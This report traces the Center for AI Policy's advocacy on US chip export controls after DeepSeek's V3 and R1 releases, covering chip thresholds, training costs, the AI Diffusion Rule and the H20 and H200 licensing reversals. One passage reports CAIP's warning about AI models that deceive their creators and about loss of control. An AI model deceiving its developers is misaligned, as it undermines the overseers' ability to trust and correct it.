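# The Center for AI Policy on DeepSeek and US Chip Export Controls

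## The organisation, the chip rules and the DeepSeek models

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small Washington advocacy group that urged the US Congress to pass binding laws on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. At the turn of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released AI models that came close to the best American ones, and in response CAIP called for stronger controls on the export of AI chips to China. These controls had already been in dispute for more than two years. The dispute involved chips whose names differ by a digit or two and rules that the US Commerce Department had rewritten twice.

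### A lobby for AI safety law

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that can lobby much more freely than a charity but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, and his colleagues worried about AI-assisted bioweapons, about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and about people gradually losing control over events to machines. They focused on Congress because it seldom repeals its laws, whereas a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI soon after taking office.

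CAIP published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A year later it revised the bill to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on officials. The revised version would require developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to undergo private audits. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a release if its staff were not satisfied with them. The bill also covered civil liability, limited emergency powers and the monitoring of AI hardware, which is the part closest to export controls.

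CAIP never had more than ten full-time employees. In about two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and got its edits into three draft bills, none of which passed. In the spring of 2025 Green-Lowe publicly appealed for money and warned that CAIP would otherwise close within about a month. Some accounts attribute the funding shortage to funders' wariness of lobbying, others to the group's own mistakes, chiefly hiring too fast. CAIP ceased most operations in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff, keeping a small reserve for confidential reviews of federal bills and for a grassroots network. Restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

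### Why chips, and what the rules forbade

Building a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced processors working together, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The American company Nvidia sells the great majority of these. The machines, software and components needed to make such chips come from the United States and a few allied countries, so the US government could hope to cut off a rival's computing power, or "compute", as it could not with ideas or data. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the country should keep "as large a lead as possible" in such technologies.

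The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave the aim as restricting China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". The controls were also aimed at commercial AI. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists among their purposes keeping the US lead in AI computing and slowing Chinese progress, partly because Beijing deliberately turns civilian technology to military use. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the rules as a series of locks, first on the chips, then on the software and machines for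 making chips, then on the parts for building those machines.

BIS set two limits for chips, and the ban applied only to chips that reached both. The first was a total processing performance of 4,800, a score that multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Interconnect speed matters because a large model does not fit on one chip, and the chips that share it must keep passing intermediate results to each other. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, reached both limits.

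Nvidia's answer was to lower one number and leave the other alone. It sold China an A800 in place of the A100 and an H800 in place of the H100, with slower links and nearly the same processing power. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's own engineers give the cut as 900 GB/s down to 400. (The CSIS guide has 300 for the H800; the engineers were using the chips.)

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that US officials assumed Chinese buyers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and that any new design for China would take years. They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips by blowing tiny electrical fuses, a feature meant for isolating manufacturing defects. Nvidia could turn an A100 into an A800 this way, while the H800 took minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the administration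 understood the problem by December 2022. It acted in October 2023, a year after the original controls. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China during that year came to more than $9 billion, though that sum includes chips with little use in AI.

The October 2023 revision dropped the interconnect test, lowered the processing threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, and added a test of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area. It barred the A800 and H800, and it extended licensing to 43 more countries to stop chips reaching China through third parties. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) summarised the message to chip designers under the heading "Don't even bother". Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

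Within weeks, Nvidia announced a redesigned chip, the H20, that the rules still allowed. It is an H100 with fewer working cores. Its processing score is above 1,600, but that is low for so large a chip, so it fell below the density limit. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". The H20 kept fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training a new one.

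In December 2024, BIS banned the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China. This memory stacks storage in layers close to the processor so that the processor does not have to wait for data, and only three companies, two of them South Korean, made it in quantity. The ban hurt Huawei in particular because its best AI processors relied on Samsung's version. BIS also added 140 more companies to its Entity List, the register of firms that need a licence to buy controlled US goods, and extended US jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. The AI Diffusion Rule followed a month later and limited chip sales to most of the world.

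The H200 also figures in the later disputes. It has the same processing speed as the H100 and 76% more memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that both chips exceed the control threshold almost tenfold, and in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* it rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 stayed off limits to China until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) opened it to case-by-case licensing.

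| Chip | What it could do | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second; 80 GB of memory; 900 GB/s link | Never |
| H800 | Nearly the H100's processing power; 80 GB of memory; 400 GB/s link | From its launch until the October 2023 revision |
| H20 | About a sixth of the H200's processing power; fast memory suited to running models | From its launch until spring 2025; by licence since summer 2025 |
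| H200 | The H100's processing power; 141 GB of faster memory | By case-by-case licence since January 2026 |

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng founded both. By mid-2022, before any of these rules existed, High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 A100 chips, and only four other companies in China had as many.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and let anyone download it. V3 is a language model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a "mixture-of-experts" design. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it activates only a few of its many specialised sub-networks, so it uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. This saves a great deal of computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rates V3 roughly level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then leading models from OpenAI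 and Anthropic, but behind both on factual questions in English.

The engineers had to work around the H800's slow links. Without changes, the chips training V3 would have spent about as long communicating as computing. The team wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that runs the two at the same time, and capped how many machines each token could be sent to. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which in theory doubles the speed.

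R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, is V3 with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers first built a trial version, R1-Zero. They gave the base model mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers and rewarded it when the final answer was right, without showing it any worked solutions by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the share of problems solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For R1, the team added several thousand examples that were easier to read, along with further rounds of training.

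### The $5.6 million

The most widely repeated figure was the cost of training V3. DeepSeek calculated it from GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. V3 went through 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 2,664,000 GPU hours. Extending the amount of text the model can handle at once took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000.

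2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 GPU hours

2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, so pre-training took about 1,300 hours, or 54 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price per chip per hour, not an amount anyone paid.

DeepSeek's reported number of GPU hours looks sound. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas that predict training compute from a model's size and data, and estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours. The reported number is still small by the standards of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of similar or lower quality, took 30.84 million hours on the better H100, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), eleven times as many as DeepSeek reported.

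But the sum covers only one successful run. The technical report expressly excludes earlier research and all the trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out the training of a separate DeepSeek reasoning model, from which V3 learned some of its skills during post-training. The sum doesn't include salaries or the computing needed to answer users' questions once the model is public. Training R1 was an additional expense, which the researchers put at 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rate, in a revised version of the R1 paper.

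Above all, a rental price leaves out what it costs to own the chips. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers and held about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including 10,000 H100s that could not have reached China legally. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put DeepSeek's total spending closer to $1 billion. These figures are roughly two to three hundred times the headline figure, but both are outside estimates, and SemiAnalysis's relies on anonymous industry sources.

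### The last week of January

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's second inauguration, and for a week the wider public took little notice. On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, a loss of more than $600 billion in value in one day. Investors reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, the world would buy fewer. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied that cheaper AI would increase its use and so the demand for chips. Nvidia's share price mostly recovered within weeks.

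The political reaction lasted longer. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a "wake-up call". Many American and Chinese commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. The law professor Angela Zhang went further, arguing that by withholding advanced chips, the United States had pushed Chinese firms to become more efficient. On that view, there was little reason to keep the controls, let alone add to them.

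The new administration did not take it up at first. On inauguration day, Trump ordered a review of export controls with instructions to close loopholes. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that he would "empower" BIS, CSET reported, but he did not promise to expand the rules. In Congress, members of both parties pressed early for tighter controls. At the start of February, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick asking him to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule and clamp down on chip smuggling.

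## What the Center for AI Policy argued after DeepSeek

In January 2024, a year before Hawley and Warren wrote their letter, CAIP sent BIS a comment supporting the October 2023 revision of the chip controls. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Revised 2023 AI Hardware Export Controls* (2024) supports the revision mainly because the earlier rules had allowed some cutting-edge chips to go to China legally. Those chips included the H800s on which DeepSeek later trained V3. CAIP also welcomed the wider list of countries and the limits on more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

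For the first weeks after R1 the record is much thinner. Only one dated text by CAIP staff from January or February 2025 has surfaced, and it is about software and asks for no new chip controls. CAIP's datable requests about chips come from March and later, so how it got from DeepSeek to tighter controls is partly a matter of inference. (The Center for AI Safety, which did argue in its newsletter that export controls still mattered after R1, is a different organisation.)

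### A case against controlling software

On February 25, 2025, Claudia Wilson, a senior policy analyst at CAIP, and Emmie Hine published *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Hawley had just introduced a bill to ban AI models from moving between the United States and China in either direction, including open models, which anyone can download. Wilson and Hine (2025) opposed controls of this kind. They argued that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and that the model would still leak through theft or middlemen. They added that chip controls already had the same problem.

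That remark is the closest the article comes to discussing chips. Though hardly favorable, it isn't an argument against chip controls. One leaked copy of a model file is enough to defeat a control on it, because the recipient can copy the file for free. But each chip has to be manufactured and shipped, so even if some get past a ban, the buyer may still have too few. CAIP could consistently oppose controls on model files and support controls on chips.

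Wilson and Hine took two lessons from DeepSeek. The most capable models had until then come from companies with closed models and a great deal of compute, and V3 and R1 broke that pattern through "algorithmic ingenuity and limited compute". But they also wrote that DeepSeek had drawn on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 "for inspiration and training", so its success was weak evidence that open models drive progress at the frontier. (OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of this. Wilson and Hine treat it as settled.)

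Instead of export controls, Wilson and Hine wanted developers to assess each model before release, based on what it adds to what people can already get. A model that could help design a biological weapon might go only to vetted researchers, while low-risk models would stay open to all. Meta had recently adopted something similar for itself, but Wilson and Hine also wanted independent oversight by an industry body or the government. They warned that treating open models as an instrument of national power could set off an "unfettered and reckless arms race".

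### Audits first, chips third on the list

Two weeks later, CAIP answered a White House request for ideas for Trump's AI Action Plan. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), dated 11 March, names third-party national security audits of advanced AI as the "number one priority". Five further recommendations follow, and the third is to hire more field agents to enforce the existing export controls on advanced AI chips. The executive summary does not mention DeepSeek, and it contains no request for a lower performance threshold or a longer list of banned chips.

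By the summer, CAIP had gone further and endorsed the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters fit advanced AI chips with a means of verifying their location. Kraus lists the act among the group's endorsements in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of CAIP's newsletter. CAIP's own model bill included hardware security requirements as well as audits.

CAIP asked for chip controls and safety rules for American companies together, and ranked the safety rules higher, but it did not make one a condition of the other. The ranking set it apart from most of the people calling for tougher controls that winter. On 30 January, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, sent a letter asking for tighter controls on the chips behind DeepSeek's model and on shipments through third countries. They wrote about American leadership, the market share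 of Chinese AI and the data of American users, and did not ask for regulation of American laboratories.

In its March response, CAIP describes AI models that deceive their creators and coach "terrorists and criminals" in cyberattacks and the design of bioweapons, and it warns that a total loss of control could kill millions of people. Concern about these dangers could justify chip controls even when they target one rival country, because a government can count and withhold chips, and doing so would limit how many developers can build such models. This argument fits what CAIP wrote, but the executive summary does not state it. The summary refers instead to American leadership, which was the language of the White House that CAIP was addressing.

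The argument is also incomplete. Keeping chips from China does nothing about an American model that goes wrong, and it may intensify the race that Wilson warned about. CAIP's answer to the first problem was audits, but it is hard to find an answer to the second in anything it published that spring.

In his farewell issue, Kraus best explains why chips still mattered despite DeepSeek's efficiency. He writes that researchers trained one of the world's best models on two chips in 2012, whereas the top models of 2025 used tens of thousands. More compute lets engineers train on more data and run more experiments, through which they discover algorithms that make training cheaper.

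Kraus does not apply the second point to DeepSeek, but it is directly relevant to V3. The widely cited $5.6 million training cost left out all the trial runs before the final one. If DeepSeek found its savings by experimenting on thousands of GPUs, then its efficiency depended partly on its chips, and a company with fewer chips would have found fewer savings. This supports tighter controls only if they would have kept chips from DeepSeek and if more chips still lead to better AI.

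### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek says it trained V3 using only H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023, so its account involves no smuggling. Researchers at the University of Virginia checked whether this account was plausible. Their paper, *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, reports no technical evidence that the company evaded the controls. The researchers could not confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that its training methods would produce the reported efficiency on that hardware.

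The finding is weaker than it sounds because, as the researchers themselves say, it is very hard to work backwards from a finished model to the chips that trained it. They could buy H800s, rebuild DeepSeek's low-level code and check for the claimed speed-up of about 45 times, but this would be slow and expensive. Even a successful test would show only that H800s could have trained the model. Technical evidence of evasion would therefore probably be missing even if DeepSeek had evaded the export controls.

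The evidence for illegal chips comes from elsewhere, including the 10,000 H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the House Select Committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek described the company as using export-controlled Nvidia chips, reportedly tens of thousands of them. But by then the controlled chips included the A100, the H800 and the H20, all of which Chinese companies could once buy legally, so a count of restricted chips does not show how many arrived illegally. Gregory Allen said in CSIS's *DeepSeek*, testimony to Congress from the same month, that there was no public evidence of large-scale chip smuggling to China before October 2023. That makes sense, since Chinese buyers could until then get nearly equivalent chips from Nvidia.

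V3 is therefore good evidence for CAIP's 2024 complaint that badly drawn rules let strong chips through. It does little to support CAIP's March 2025 request for field agents, because agents could not have stopped a sale that the law allowed. The 10,000 H100s, if they exist, are better evidence for that request.

RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, put the gap in the rules at the centre of its reply to the sceptics. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which first appeared in The Wire China on 5 February, criticises the Commerce Department's long delay in barring the H800. Had the department moved faster, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, with 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. Some rough arithmetic shows what that would have meant. If the H800 computes about as fast as the H100, and computing speed sets the pace, V3's 54 days of pre-training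 on 2,048 chips become:

54 days × 6.7 ≈ 362 days

DeepSeek could instead have kept to its schedule by legally buying about 13,700 H20s. An earlier correction would have made V3 slower or several times more expensive to train, but not impossible.

RAND gives a second example of a gap in the rules that was closed late. In October 2024, reports revealed that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had also produced at least hundreds of thousands of export-controlled AI dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei. BIS addressed this with a new rule for chip foundries in January 2025. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concludes, much as RAND does, that DeepSeek used its hardware well but still needed highly sophisticated chips, which it got through gaps and delays in the rules.

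### Whether scarcity helped

The best objection to all this is that DeepSeek was short of chips but benefited from the shortage. John Villasenor made this case on 29 January in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He argued that the controls, which are meant to slow Chinese AI, may be speeding it up, because engineers who cannot get more compute learn to use what they have more efficiently. He also argued that American companies lose sales abroad while the United States gains little in AI leadership in return.

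Scarcity can explain some of DeepSeek's ingenuity. Its engineers wrote DualPipe because the H800's links were slow, and they would have had less reason to do so with H100s. But the mixture-of-experts design and the 8-bit arithmetic save money on any chip, so even a laboratory with all the chips it wanted would have reason to use them, either to cut the cost of training or to get a better model for the same money. Showing that scarcity left the company better off would require a comparison with a DeepSeek that had plenty of chips, and there isn't one.

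*Closing the Loopholes* (Yuan, 2025) quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying that money had never been the problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". RAND also relies on Liang's view that the embargo was his main constraint. His remark is more credible than most founders' remarks about their difficulties because he had no obvious motive to tell Washington that its policy was working. However, he made it in 2024, before V3 was out, and a ban can hurt a company and still make its engineers more resourceful. The remark is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that the controls did nothing than against the idea that they backfired.

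The lost sales are harder to dismiss, because Nvidia had been earning substantial income in China. Whether that income is worth giving up depends on what China could do with the chips, and therefore on the value of compute.

A day after Villasenor's article, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). The paper calls the view that export controls are futile shortsighted, and proposes location verification for chips, a whistleblower programme and a modernised BIS. Of all the replies, it is the closest to CAIP's eventual list of demands, and it came out months before CAIP's farewell issue named the Chip Security Act among its endorsements.

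### What more chips are worth

Greater efficiency can make each chip more useful without replacing the need for chips. If a new method makes every chip do ten times as much useful work, a laboratory with 2,000 chips has the equivalent of 20,000, and one with 20,000 has the equivalent of 200,000. The larger laboratory is still ten times ahead. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could copy them and apply them to far more hardware.

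Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", an essay that ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) discusses. Training costs had been falling for years, he wrote, and companies had spent the savings on smarter models. He saw V3 as an expected result of that trend, close in performance to American models that were seven to ten months older. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion. CAIP agreed that chips were important, but its first demand was for outside audits of companies like his.

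CSET asked whether the leading developers still have enough reason to pay to be first if competitors can match them quickly and cheaply. Without that incentive, an advantage in chips could go unused.

Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst, replied to the sceptics in Lawfare, a national security publication. According to chatainews' *Analysts debate export-control strategy* (2025), he argued that the controls were meant to deny China a whole AI computing ecosystem, so one excellent Chinese model does not refute them. This is a fair account of why chips matter, since a company needs them to serve its users and run its next experiments as well as to train models. But it also makes the policy difficult to test, because almost any single Chinese success is compatible with it. Ball's own figures slightly weaken the argument. He said the largest R1 model cost 27 times less to use than o1, and a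 country whose models are that cheap to run needs fewer chips to serve the same number of people.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited admissions by DeepSeek and other Chinese firms that they were short of compute. But AEI, a Washington think tank, pointed to a Chinese model released that month that may match Anthropic's powerful Mythos model at cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese-made chips. This counts against the claim that a top model requires American chips, though one model does not show that China can make enough chips for everything else.

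These replies all address who is ahead, which was only part of the question for CAIP. After the tenfold improvement, the laboratory with 2,000 chips is no closer to its rival, but it can build things that used to take 20,000 chips. If one of those things is a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the danger remains even if someone else has a better model. Greater efficiency therefore weakens the case for controls as a way to keep dangerous abilities scarce, though not as a way to keep a lead.

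Open release further weakens chip export controls. Ball noted that DeepSeek released smaller versions of R1 that run on a good laptop, and no rule about data-centre chips can recall those copies. The release assessments that Wilson and Hine wanted would not have helped with R1 either, because DeepSeek was not an American developer.

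## The AI Diffusion Rule and Nvidia's opposition, 2025 to 2026

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, its most ambitious chip rule so far, on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1. Earlier controls had restricted sales of advanced AI chips only to listed countries. The new rule required exporters to get a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world, unless an exception applied. Biden officials said they wanted to keep chips and some AI models from adversaries while making sales to friendly countries easier, according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). Nvidia denounced the rule at once, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later.

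### What a buyer in India could have imported

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the top tier held the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and companies from these countries could keep buying chips almost without limit. The bottom tier, about two dozen countries including China, Russia and Iran, remained under a near-total ban. Most of the new restrictions applied to the roughly 150 countries in between.

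India was one of these. An Indian company could have bought a modest number of chips each year without a licence, provided that its owners were not based in a bottom-tier country. BIS set the limit at 26.9 million points of total processing performance, the same score as in its earlier chip limits. For the H100, with its 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, this gives:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 points per chip

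26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 chips a year

BIS intended the rule's exception to cover amounts of computing power too small to threaten national security, and the White House put the limit at roughly 1,700 chips. But DeepSeek had just trained V3 on 2,048 chips that were no faster than the ones counted in that limit. At the same speed per chip, 1,699 chips would have finished V3's pre-training in about 65 days instead of 54.

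A company that wanted a large data centre in India could have applied to become a "national validated end user". With that status, it could have built up the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips there by the end of 2027, under a ceiling that rose each quarter. BIS set the ceilings to keep such companies one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need.

American and allied cloud companies could apply for a "universal" version, which let them build data centres in many countries. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and less than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company that owned a million chips could therefore have placed just under 70,000 in India. Buyers who qualified for none of these schemes had to apply for an ordinary licence.

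The rule also put the first US export controls on model weights, the parameters that let anyone who obtains them run the model. The control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would normally refuse a licence to send those weights outside the top tier. The rule exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each release of a stronger open model would have narrowed the control.

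A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3 came close to the best American models, but training it took only about a thirtieth of the threshold amount of compute. A closed American model trained as efficiently would not have been subject to the control.

The rule took effect immediately, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. This left the decision to Trump.

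### Nvidia's case

Nvidia had usually left arguments about Washington policy to its trade associations, according to Fortune (2025), but it responded to the rule under its own name. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that the administration had drafted its more than 200 pages in secret. He argued that officials would control how American companies designed and sold chips, computers and software around the world. Because the rule covered technology found in ordinary gaming PCs, he wrote, it would make American companies less competitive without improving security. He also praised the first Trump administration and said he looked forward to a return to similar policies.

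Nvidia sold most of the chips in question, so limits on foreign buyers were largely limits on Nvidia's sales. That is a reason to check its claims, though not to dismiss them. The claim about gaming hardware is hard to check because Finkle names no product. Buyers in allied countries faced almost no limits anyway, and the exception for small orders would have covered many other buyers. His claim that the rule "would do nothing" is unsupported because he doesn't address smuggling, the main security reason for a rule that reached beyond China.

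Ten days later, Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) made a fuller case against the rule. It argued that cloud companies would use their 7% allowance in each of three big markets, such as India and Brazil, taking up 21 of their 25 percentage points and leaving very little for most other countries. The few companies with universal status would profit from the shortage and lobby to keep their privileges. Countries that could not rely on American chips would invest in other suppliers, including Chinese ones, and American chipmakers would lose income that paid for their next generation of products.

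Brookings treats the 25% and 7% limits as caps on sales, but the passage of the rule it quotes applies them to computing power that a company itself owns. The limits therefore restricted where a cloud company could build, and a middle-tier buyer could still seek chips by the other routes. The prediction about rival suppliers is stronger, at least over the long run. In early 2025 a country turned away by Nvidia had few other suppliers, because Huawei, the obvious Chinese alternative, had just lost legal access to the memory its best chips used. But data centres last for years, and a government planning one would have reason to worry about depending on a quota set in Washington.

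CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* raises a different problem. The rule exempted open models, which would have given developers in middle-tier countries an incentive to release their models openly. China was already the leading contributor to open AI, so a rule meant to preserve the American lead could have helped build a rival system around Chinese models. DeepSeek made this more plausible a week after the rule came out.

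### Sales to China and sales to everyone else

Defenders of the rule replied that the two kinds of sale were connected. Chips sold legally in Southeast Asia can be shipped on to China, and caps would have left middle-tier countries with fewer spare chips to divert. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes another advantage of the rule. By restricting exports everywhere, BIS could require data-centre companies to track their chips and report their locations in exchange for exceptions. Rhodium Group thought the rule's aims matched Trump's "America First" policy on AI, but called its design highly interventionist.

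Whether this justified limits on 150 countries depends on how many chips were leaking and whether a narrower remedy could stop the leak. The Foundation for American Innovation preferred narrower remedies. It said its own proposals, including location verification, would support the Diffusion Rule, but it described most of them as simpler and aimed at China, whereas the rule was meant to manage data-centre investment worldwide.

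One can support a ban on sales to China and still oppose the Diffusion Rule. The debate after DeepSeek often failed to distinguish the two policies because "export controls" referred to both. DeepSeek had bought its H800s under the older rules, and exporters did not yet have to comply with the Diffusion Rule's licence requirements when R1 came out. R1 was therefore evidence about the older controls and could not show whether quotas for India or Brazil would work. Both sides nevertheless soon cited it in arguments over the new rule.

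### Where CAIP stood

CAIP seems never to have taken a public position on the rule's chip limits or on Nvidia's campaign against them. Its staff's clearest reference to the rule is a sentence in Wilson and Hine's article for Just Security, which notes that the rule's controls on AI models covered only closed ones. Wilson and Hine suggest that open models were exempted partly because of the backlash against a California AI safety bill that had covered them. They oppose extending export controls to open models but do not say whether the controls on closed ones were right.

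The article followed a longer CAIP report, *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance* (Wilson and Hine, 2025), published on 11 February. Wilson and Hine warned that controls on open models could weaken American power by "introducing friction for other countries to use American technology". Nvidia and Brookings were making a similar argument about chips. Wilson and Hine did not apply theirs to chips, and they had some reason not to, since a country can switch to another free model much more easily than it can find another supplier like Nvidia. They also noted that Chinese developers of open models named access to compute as a bottleneck, which supports the controls on China but does not settle what to do about India.

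CAIP's other statements suggest some sympathy for controls beyond China, but not necessarily for this rule. In January 2024 it welcomed the extension of licensing to more countries, and in March 2025 it asked for more agents to enforce existing controls. It could hold both positions without supporting national quotas.

Kraus's farewell issue, published after the administration had abandoned the rule, does not mention it. He lists OpenAI's plan for a one-gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates, a middle-tier country under the rule, simply as a sign of how fast AI hardware was spreading. In the same list, he gives Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue as $39.1 billion, up from $3.3 billion just over three years earlier, without criticising the company.

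CAIP had interests too. It sold no chips, but it raised money to lobby for AI safety law, which gave it a reason to present the dangers of AI as urgent, while Nvidia had a reason to play them down. Only Nvidia was a party to this dispute, though, and CAIP's publications don't establish why CAIP stayed out. It may have done so because its first priority was audits of American developers, because it had fewer than a dozen employees, or because supporting a Biden rule would have alienated Republican allies.

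### The rescission and the missing replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. It promised a formal notice and, later, a replacement. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, an argument similar to Nvidia's. CSET reported that Oracle, which builds data centres, had also opposed the rule.

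The Trump administration then came close to reviving the idea. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Commerce Department officials had drafted rules requiring government permission for almost all exports of AI chips. According to the March issue of *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the procedure would have depended on how much computing power the buyer wanted. Some buyers might have had to disclose their business models or admit American inspectors. For the largest projects, the United States would have approved exports only to allies that promised strict security and "matching" investments in American AI.

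This draft kept the Biden rule's worldwide licence requirement, which the industry had objected to most, but replaced the fixed tiers with bargaining over each deal. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai write that the administration withdrew the draft before issuing it. The government issued further export restrictions on 16 November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), but no successor to the three-tier system is known to have come into force.

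Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American policy since the rescission "inconsistent and mercurial". The administration relaxed controls on some advanced chips while Congress tried to tighten them, and allies with companies in the same supply chain had to plan for both.

### The H20 and the H200

The administration changed direction more sharply on China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the October 2023 limits, and in July it let them resume. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August it emerged that the US government would also take 15% of the revenue as a condition of the sales. Security controls do not normally come with a price, and adding one made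 it harder to tell what the administration thought the risk was.

In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* reported that the government would collect 25% and that other American chipmakers would get similar permission for comparable products. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 is far more powerful and is good for training models as well as running them.

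BIS put the decision into its licensing policy in January 2026. It would review applications case by case. The January issue of *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) lists third-party testing and a 50% limit on volume among the conditions. The 25% became a tariff, and because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them to China.

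Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The US government eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though its own companies were short of computing power.

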